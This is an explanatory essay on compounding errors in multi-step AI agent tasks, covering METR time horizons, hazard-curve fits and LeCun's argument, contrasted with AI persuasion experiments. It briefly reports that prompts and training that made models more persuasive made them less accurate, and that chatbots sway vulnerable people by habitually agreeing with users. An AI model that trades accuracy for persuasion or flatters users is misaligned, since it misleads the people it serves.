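# Why mistakes compound in multi-step AI agent tasks but not in persuasive messages

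## The two kinds of task and the claim about them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to what a person writes. Companies and researchers now use them for two kinds of task. In the first, software lets the model take one action after another, such as searching a database, running code or paying for something, until a job is finished. In the second, the model only writes text meant to change somebody's mind. Models make mistakes in both, but the mistakes seem to do far more damage in the first. That would be one explanation of how an AI system could become very persuasive while still being unreliable at multi-step tasks.

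### A trip in twenty actions

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Manchester to Lisbon, on to Marrakesh and then home, with a hotel in each city and a budget of £1,500. An AI system reads the request. For each of the three flights, it searches the timetable, reads the fare rules, places a hold and confirms. For each of the two hotels, it searches, checks the dates and books. Finally, it retrieves the itinerary, which makes twenty actions in all. At the eighth, it holds the flight to Marrakesh for the 14th instead of the 13th. The other nineteen actions are correct, but the traveller still has no bed in Lisbon on the night of the 13th and an empty room in Marrakesh.

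A system like this is an *agent*, a language model run in a loop where it takes an action, gets the result and chooses the next action. Researchers call the surrounding software the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, points out that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The survey uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting. Here the word covers the harness too, because it makes no difference to a traveller which part held the wrong flight.

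A *step* is one action or decision in an agent's run that can be right or wrong. The steps of the Manchester trip are similar to those in *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents in a travel setting where they search for flights, hold one, confirm the booking and fetch the itinerary.

The trip is also an *all-or-nothing task*, meaning one that counts as done only if every necessary step ends up correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent succeeds if and only if it leaves the airline's database in the expected final state. An agent that holds the wrong flight isn't penalized if it notices the mistake and releases the flight. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a successor of the same test, in which the score is zero unless the database matches exactly and the agent has told the customer every fact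 the case requires. Compliance with the airline's policies carries no weight of its own.

A single mistake can also make a travel plan fail, even when the agent doesn't have to book anything. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen agents on travel requests, using an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. A plan counted as a success only if it met all the applicable criteria out of nine, which included budget, travel times and whether the hotels existed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, succeeded on 46.2% of the 533 solvable requests, while the median agent succeeded on 6.6%.

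For GPT-5.6, those figures mostly reflect one weak skill rather than small errors piling up. It passed eight of the nine dimensions at least 86.7% of the time, but passed the ninth only 46.3% of the time. That dimension concerned needs the traveller had not spelled out, such as the facilities a family with children would want. An all-or-nothing score alone cannot show whether failures came from many small slips or one large gap.

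Strict scoring does not lead to a low pass rate for every agent, either. TravelPlanner, an older test, requires a plan to meet 13 constraints at once. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that on the test's harder requests, a standard agent loop called ReAct passed 2.1% of the time. The paper's own system divides the planning among several agents and passed 36.8% of the time.

Researchers often compare agents across tasks of different sizes by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human times. The time horizon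 is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A time horizon measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long an agent can run by itself. If a competent travel clerk needs an hour for the Manchester trip, it is a one-hour task, even if an agent finishes it in four minutes. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so an agent may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

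METR also restricts what counts as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are, for its purposes, a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same goes for travel. An agent that books single flights for twenty strangers might take as many actions as the Manchester trip requires, but one wrong date would spoil one stranger's journey and leave nineteen intact. It is the dependence of the whole result on each part that makes the multi-leg trip fragile. (METR's own tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its published horizons should not be applied to travel without further evidence.)

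### A case for insulating homes

Now suppose a model is trying to persuade a reader that the government should pay to insulate older houses. The reader begins at 45 on a scale where 0 is complete disagreement and 100 is complete agreement. The model makes twenty factual claims about heating bills, winter illness and the cost of the programme. One of them wrongly gives the payback time of a similar scheme abroad as four years, when it was nine. One paragraph is clumsy and mostly repeats the one before it. The reader finishes the message and answers 55.

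The reader is invented, but the set-up is close to real experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, and asked them before and after how much they agreed with a statement. Twenty claims is also realistic. One version of GPT-4o, prompted to argue from facts and evidence, averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so a persuasive conversation can contain as many chances for error as a fair-sized agent task.

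The *persuasive effect* is the average shift in people's stated agreement, in percentage points, compared with a control group. The comparison is needed because people's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the argument. In a later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that both groups talked to an AI but only one heard a case for the policy.

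This measure is a matter of degree. A message that moves people by six points has done less than one that moves them by ten, but it has not failed in the way a trip with a missing night fails. The measure also does not depend on whether the message's claims are true, so if the false payback time helped to move the reader, it raised the persuasive effect.

### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that one uncorrected mistake can ruin the trip, while the case for insulation can still persuade despite several, so the same error rate produces a weak agent and a strong persuader. A model that gets one thing in twenty wrong has a per-step reliability, the probability of doing a single step correctly, of 95%. If the trip requires twenty correct steps, no error is repaired and errors are independent, the model gets the whole trip right only about 36% of the time. If the message makes twenty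 claims, on average one will be false, and the nineteen true ones may persuade the reader anyway.

This argument assumes that the agent's steps are all necessary and that its mistakes stay uncorrected. An agent that reads its final itinerary and spots the missing night can often still change the flight. The argument also assumes that the reader of a persuasive message either misses the false claim or doesn't hold it against the rest of the message, and that the remaining claims are persuasive enough without it. If the reader cares only about the payback time and looks it up, the message may be as badly damaged as the trip.

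"The same error rate" is also misleading because the two errors are failures at different things. Booking the wrong date is a failure at the task the traveller set, whereas misstating the payback time is a failure of accuracy in a message whose task was to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, where particular prompts and training methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. Failures of persuasion would be things like insulting the reader or answering an objection she never raised. These may be rare, or a single one may end the conversation, but a count of false claims doesn't measure them in either case. One wrong step in twenty and one false claim in twenty are therefore less comparable than they seem.

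### Altman's prediction

The claim fits well with a much-quoted forecast by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 25 October 2023 he posted on X that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the one-sentence post in full. Altman gave no reason in it for why persuasion would come first, and he did not mention errors, steps or forgiving readers. He also did not define "superhuman", which could mean better than an ordinary person, better than the best human advocates, or well beyond either.

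At the time, people other than Altman raised the idea that persuasion tolerates mistakes. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023), a Fox News article, noted that Altman had not elaborated on the strange outcomes and collected reactions from commentators. Aiden Buzzetti, who heads a political group called the Bull Moose Project, thought the fear misplaced, and took the fact that ChatGPT still made up books and articles as a sign that it was weak at persuasion. Phil Siegel, the founder of a disaster-preparedness organisation, thought some AI was already persuasive enough to worry about. He said an AI that drew incorrect conclusions could still persuade people that it was right, and that human experts often convince people of things that turn out to be untrue. Neither offered experimental evidence, but their comments are much closer to the claim than anything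 in Altman's post.

Later commentary explained the forecast differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) concluded that events had proved him right, and attributed chatbots' influence to constant availability, a personal tone and a habit of agreeing with the user. Much of its evidence consists of lawsuits and reports about vulnerable people. These cases are serious, but they do not show that chatbots persuade the average person better than a skilled human does. According to the episode description of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman had by then come to worry more about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover, which is also a separate issue from tolerance of error.

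The persuasion half of the forecast has better support now than it had in 2023. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. This doesn't show whether tolerance of errors is the reason, and the order Altman predicted could come about for other reasons. One could even argue for the reverse order, since people have always practised persuasion on each other and very few have ever been good at mathematics.

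### Messages and conversations

People sometimes describe persuasion as a "one-shot" task, in contrast to the agent's long run of actions. The label covers two kinds of persuasion. One is a static message, such as a leaflet or a post, which the model writes and the reader reads with no further exchange. The other is a short conversation, which is one-shot only in the sense that it happens once and is over in minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each consisting of a message from the participant and a reply.

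Errors can behave differently in a leaflet and in a conversation. If the false payback time appears in a leaflet, the model can't correct it and the reader can't question the model about it. In a conversation, she can ask where the figure came from. The model may then withdraw it, defend it, or make things worse by inventing a source. A conversation is a sequence of actions in which each reply depends on what came before, so its structure partly resembles that of the agent's run. Evidence that readers overlook a false sentence in a leaflet would not show that they overlook one in a conversation.

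The effects differ in size as well. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the model. Conversation moved people further, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which implies that the static messages moved people by about 7 points. Part of this gap may be due to the additional material in a conversation rather than the back-and-forth. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, so a single reply was typically longer than the entire static message in the earlier work. Comparisons between separate studies are riskier still. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an argument by Dehnert and Mongeau that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems with different degrees of interactivity.

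### What would settle it

Whether the claim is right depends on three questions. The first is whether errors multiply over an agent's run. They might instead cluster in the tasks that are too hard for it, or agents might catch enough of them to make the simple calculation far too pessimistic. The second is whether readers forgive a false claim or just don't notice it, and what they do once they find out. The third is whether the difference will persist as models improve, since an agent that almost never takes a wrong step has few errors to compound. Improvement is already difficult to measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

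## The arithmetic of many steps

The 36% chance of a correct Manchester trip comes from multiplying 0.95 by itself twenty times. If the agent attempted the trip 100 times, it would get the first action right in about 95 attempts and the second right in 95% of those, leaving about 90 attempts without a mistake. About 66 would still have no mistakes after the eighth action, where the agent in the example held the flight for the wrong day, and about 36 after the twentieth.

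The same reasoning works for any number of steps. Suppose a task has n necessary steps and the agent does each one correctly with probability p. Suppose also that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Then:

chance of success = pⁿ

| Per-step reliability (p) | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
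| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A figure of 36% or 37% appears in every row because in each of those cases the agent averages one error per run. Some runs contain two or three errors, so more than a third contain none. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that pⁿ can never exceed exp(−(1 − p)n), where (1 − p)n is the average number of errors. For a reliable agent the two are nearly equal, so its chance of success is about 37% if it averages one error per run, 14% if it averages two and 5% if it averages three. An average of one error might be a respectable record for a message with twenty claims, but an agent with that average fails an all-or-nothing task almost two times in three.

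Engineers used this formula long before anyone applied it to language models, and they call it Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. When a machine's parts are in series, the machine fails if any part fails. If the parts fail independently, the machine's reliability is the product of theirs. Two parts with reliabilities of 95% and 80% make a machine that works 76% of the time, which is worse than its weaker part. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that if n parts each have reliability p, the machine's reliability is pⁿ.

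The usual remedy is to put parts in parallel, so that the system works if either part does. Two 80% parts in series work 64% of the time, but in parallel they work 96% of the time. The Manchester trip has no spares, since a second room in Marrakesh doesn't make up for a missing one in Lisbon. The case for insulation is a little closer to the parallel arrangement, because the heating bills alone might persuade a reader. The comparison is loose, though, because a false claim can make the reader distrust the other claims.

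### How long a task can be

Turning the formula round gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to some level s:

n = ln s / ln p

At 99% per step, the agent's chance of success reaches 50% at n = 68.97, so it falls just below half at the 69th step. At 95% per step, n is only 13.5. In the trip example, that puts the chance of success below half at the fourteenth action, as the agent finishes with flights and starts on hotels.

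To finish 90% of 100-step tasks, an agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time, or make one error in roughly 950 steps. For the trip, 90% success requires 99.5% reliability per action. One customer in ten would still get a holiday that goes wrong, and reducing that to one in a hundred would require an agent that errs about once in 2,000 actions.

The same formula means that small gains in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that when p is close to 1, an agent has an even chance of completing a task of about ln 2 / (1 − p) steps, or 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, so going from 99% to 99.5% takes the agent from 69 steps to 138. The same improvement adds more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than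 one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

This is why Sinha and colleagues think that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing. For an agent to go from finishing one-step tasks half the time to finishing two-step tasks half the time, its per-step reliability must rise from 50% to 71%. Going from 64 steps to 128 only takes a rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps. In their experiment, GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula would require a per-step reliability of about 99.99%.

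The formula shows how much agents would gain each time their error rates halved, but it gives no reason to expect that the halving will continue. If the last few kinds of error are much harder to remove than the earlier ones, it may still be a long time before agents can complete long tasks.

### From steps to hours

Counting steps is awkward because the size of a step is arbitrary. Holding and confirming a flight could be one action or two, depending on the airline's software. The time a skilled person would need is a less arbitrary measure. Researchers can switch from steps to time by using a *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far.

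If the hazard is constant, so that the agent is no more likely to fail in the fiftieth minute of human working time than in the first, its chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the task's length. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that the 50% time horizon would then be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

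The constant hazard also fixes the relation between horizons at different success rates. The horizon at success rate s is ln s / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. For 80% success, this comes to 0.32. For 90% it is about a seventh, and for 99% about 1/69. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon is about 39 minutes and its 99% horizon is less than two minutes. (The number 69 appears again because it is the same calculation: 69 tasks in a row, each done with 99% reliability, leave the agent with even odds.)

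Suppose the Manchester trip would take a travel clerk an hour, with three minutes for each of the twenty actions. At 95% reliability per action, the agent's half-life is about 41 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. Its chance of getting the whole trip right is 36%, as before. If a couple each need such a trip and their holiday depends on both going right, the chance falls to 13%.

In this model, how a task is divided doesn't affect its risk. As Ord explains, one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Halving the hazard also doubles the horizon at every success rate. An agent's 99% horizon therefore reaches any given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon does, so an agent could be impressive at a kind of task for quite some time before anyone could safely let it do one unsupervised. All of this depends on the hazard being roughly constant,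 which Ord found plausible for METR's early results but did not test formally.

### LeCun's argument about long text

The best-known use of the formula in AI concerns text rather than actions. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call this *autoregressive* generation. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a presentation for a debate at New York University. He supposed that every token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with p = 1 − e. Training can reduce e but not to zero, so sufficiently long answers are bound to go wrong, and LeCun concluded that a different kind of model was needed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive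 Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the argument to a paper that LeCun published in 2022.

Even a small e makes at least one error likely over many steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that an error rate of 1% per token gives an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens.

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, quotes a commenter called Razied on why a model doesn't simply carry on correctly after a bad token. In Razied's example, ChatGPT is analysing a chess game and writes that a player has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model now has to continue a text unlike those it learned from. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make even less sense. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Razied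 saw little gain in halving the error rate, which would be an outstanding feat but "merely doubles" the length of a coherent text.

If the argument held for all long text, persuasive messages would fail too. The average AI reply in the 2026 persuasion experiments was roughly 400 tokens long. If e were 1% per token, only about one reply in fifty would be free of errors, yet those replies persuaded people. Either e was far lower than 1%, or most of what might count as an error in a token didn't matter for persuasion.

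One reply to LeCun develops the second possibility. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these carry most of the risk. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, so the model rarely gets them wrong. They replace the single error rate with two, one for the k key tokens and one for the others:

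P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each of the 90 key tokens in a 1,000-token text and never errs on the rest, the text comes out correct about 40% of the time. The original formula, which applies the 1% error rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives about 0.004%.

However, if key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, this slows the decay but doesn't stop it. A 10,000-token text would have 900 key tokens and about a 0.01% chance of being correct. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark. Also, a token that depends on distant context may not be one that decides whether the answer is right.

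*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) provides more direct evidence on that point, from mathematical reasoning. It identifies tokens in wrong solutions after which no sampled continuation reached the right answer. Replacing these tokens raised accuracy significantly. They often differed from the tokens that human annotators had marked as the error, so a solution may become unrecoverable somewhere other than at the visible mistake.

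For agents, I suspect the reply about key tokens concedes more than it appears to.

It replaces a count of tokens with a count of decisions, which is what n already meant for the Manchester trip. The agent may write thousands of harmless tokens around the choice of the 14th over the 13th, but it still has to get that choice right.

The other main reply is that later text can correct earlier text. In the comments on the forum post, a reader whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern objected that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, then notice and revise it. The probability of error can therefore fall after rising, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model might predict each token very well but still slip occasionally, and that a program that checks its output and backtracks could then recover the correct answer. Miranda accepts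 the algebra but considers it an open question whether it describes the systems people actually run.

LeCun has accepted part of this. He said in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he still saw language models as essentially a dead end.

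### Four assumptions

Whether n counts tokens, actions or minutes, the formula needs the following to be true:

1. Every step is necessary.
2. Every step is equally reliable.
3. Errors are independent of one another.
4. Nobody repairs an error.

The formula underestimates the chance of success if n includes unnecessary steps. An agent that looks at a hotel it never books can misread the price without harming anyone. The number of actions in an agent's log is therefore a poor guide to n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run is often a result of errors rather than a cause of them.

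Differences in reliability matter most when they are between tasks. Suppose half of all trips are so simple that the agent never errs, and on the other half it gets each action right 90% of the time. It still averages 95% per action, but it completes 56% of trips instead of 36%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if errors can be related in any way, the chance of success lies between 1 minus the sum of the error rates and the reliability of the weakest step. For the trip at 95% per action, that range is 0% to 95%. The agent would succeed 95% of the time if all its errors fell in the same few runs, and never if every run contained exactly one error. At 99% per action, the range is 80% to 99%, and pⁿ gives 82%, near the bottom. For a fairly reliable agent, then, related errors can make the true success rate much higher than pⁿ but only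 slightly lower.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to simulated web services, with numbers close to the trip's. GPT-5.5 completed single subtasks 94.9% of the time, which predicts about 35% for a chain of twenty. It completed 72.7% of those chains. The paper's 90% interval, from 45.5% to 90.9%, is wide but excludes 35%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some of the checks on earlier subtasks. The paper's other explanation is that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too.

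When one mistake leads to others, averaging over every step gives a p that is too low for predicting how many runs finish without a mistake. The average includes steps after the first mistake, but if nobody repairs errors, the run has already failed by then, and further mistakes can't lower the chance of success.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding text never brings a faulty output closer to the correct one, so later tokens can't repair an earlier error. This assumption fits some actions well and others poorly. The agent can release a flight it has put on hold, but if it has bought a non-refundable ticket for the 14th, noticing the mistake won't get the money back.

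## What agents' success rates show about compounding

METR's time-horizon data are well suited to checking whether agents have a constant hazard, because they cover more than 30 models on tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Work in 2025 suggested that the hazard is constant, while work in early 2026 suggested that it falls as the task goes on. By late 2026, there was a good argument that the data couldn't show a fall at all.

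### How METR fits its curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method using 170 tasks. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a programmer three seconds. One of the longest is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. For tasks with no timings from skilled people, METR uses a researcher's estimate. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The curve that METR fits to the results is this:

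S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The curve is log-logistic. METR borrowed the approach from the study of exams, where a student's chance of answering correctly falls as the questions get harder. METR uses human time as the measure of difficulty. The formula has no term for steps or accumulated errors.

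AI agents clearly succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in agents' average success. But this is weak evidence of compounding, because long tasks might just be harder than short ones.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In 2025 Ord proposed that a simpler curve would do:

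S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the constant-hazard curve, where h is the agent's half-life. Ord plotted it against METR's results for six agents. It fit some agents better than METR's curve did and others worse, and it fit about as well overall with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, and Ord thought the difference was small enough to be noise.

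He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure is fatal, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, METR's agents were failing much as in the Manchester trip example. METR's human testers seemed to be different. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so with a constant hazard they should have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

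Hamilton (2026) found a constant hazard implausible, partly because hazards in biology rarely stay constant. People are much more likely to die in infancy than in the years after it. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If the shape κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For METR's human testers, κ was about 0.37. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard falls by about a quarter at a κ of 0.6 and about a third at 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human figure.

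In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis on 4 February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He estimated that κ was about 0.6 for the typical agent. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours:

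| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 min 44 s | 39 min | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 s | 18 min | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 1 min 13 s | 30 min | 20% |

METR's log-logistic curve also has a falling hazard whenever β is 1 or less, so its prediction for the eight-hour task is consistent with the Weibull's, but the two curves give different predictions for short tasks. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord estimates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and he considers it unknown which is right.

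METR's data can't distinguish the Weibull curve from the log-logistic. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven. METR (2026) also found little difference between the two on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's older suite had 170, and the enlarged one introduced in January has 228 (METR, 2026).

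The Weibull curve is hard to take literally for very short tasks. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, people would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take them less than a tenth of a second.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 looks like an especially clear case against a constant hazard. On METR's older suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, or 0.32 times its 50% horizon instead of 0.09.

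These two horizons determine the other curves, with β at 0.58 for the log-logistic and κ at 0.48 for the Weibull. The 99% horizon is then about seven seconds under the log-logistic and about two and a half seconds under the Weibull, compared with more than four minutes under a constant hazard with the same half-life. The two falling-hazard curves therefore differ less than threefold at 99% when fitted to the same two points, far less than the gap Ord describes.

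However, this check is weaker than it looks. METR reads both horizons off a fitted log-logistic curve, so their ratio depends only on the curve's slope, which is easily distorted. METR found that occasional failures on tasks that should be very easy make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To test this, it altered the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results included more successes, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. In March 2026, METR also removed a term from its fitting procedure because it had been making every curve slightly too shallow.

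The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain too. In a METR (2026) note on the limits of the measure, a researcher said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the results from METR's older suite with a different procedure and got a 50% horizon of 2 hours 12 minutes for Opus 4.5. The slope of that fit implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This may help explain a result that puzzled Ord. He had expected Opus 4.5's κ to be close to the human one because of the gap between its two horizons, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. If the fitting produced part of that gap, the estimate is less surprising.

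### Mixing easy tasks with hard ones

Even if every curve had a falling hazard, that wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR's two-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones, not the same tasks with an hour added, and tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Suppose also that the agent's hazard stays at 10% per hour throughout an easy task and 50% per hour throughout a hard one.

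| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The agent's hazard is constant on every task, but it appears to nearly halve between the first hour and the fourth if you look only at the last two columns. As tasks get longer, the agent fails almost all the hard ones, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy tasks, where the hazard is always 10%. At three hours, easy tasks already make up 85% of its successes.

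Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, but his retraction doesn't discuss it. Zhao shows that a mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. A mixture of tasks whose hazards *rise* can produce these curves too. Zhao also simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard. Although none of these hazards fell, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.532, which is lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as typical of agents.

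On a log-logistic curve, β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Even METR's ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 is therefore compatible with a constant hazard on every task, provided the tasks differ enough.

METR's tasks seem to differ a lot. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time a task takes a person is little help in predicting whether an agent can do it.

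*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also lets tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. For a randomly chosen task of a given length, the 80% horizon was only 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. Moss first described METR's figures as applying to tasks of average difficulty, but accepted a correction from METR staff that their method is closer to the random-task kind. A similar analysis by a statistician who works with METR gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent leading models. The 80% horizon therefore depends a great deal on how the analyst handles hard tasks.

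Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are less accurate. Misplacing tasks on the time axis tends to make the fitted curve too shallow, which again makes a constant hazard look like a falling one.

### Running the same task twice

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks helps show whether they differ in difficulty, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces more repeated successes than equally hard tasks with the same average success rate. In the two-group example, the agent completes 53% of two-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed twice in a row on 28% of them. With the mix, it succeeds twice on 66% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 36% overall.

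The agent's success rate on four-hour tasks is also 36%, because with a constant hazard, doing a two-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a four-hour task once. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

Zhao turns this into a test by comparing the rate at which an agent succeeds on a task twice with its single-run success rate on longer tasks. If the two rates match when the longer tasks are twice the length, the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls during a task, the rates match at more than twice the length, because the later hours of a long task are safer than the start of a second run. With a κ of 0.6 inside each task, for example, they match at 3.2 times the length. If the hazard rises, they match at less than twice the length.

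Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of cases in METR's runs, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the agent's success depended only on how long the task takes a human. GPT-5 was therefore fairly typical in succeeding on either every attempt or none at many two-hour tasks.

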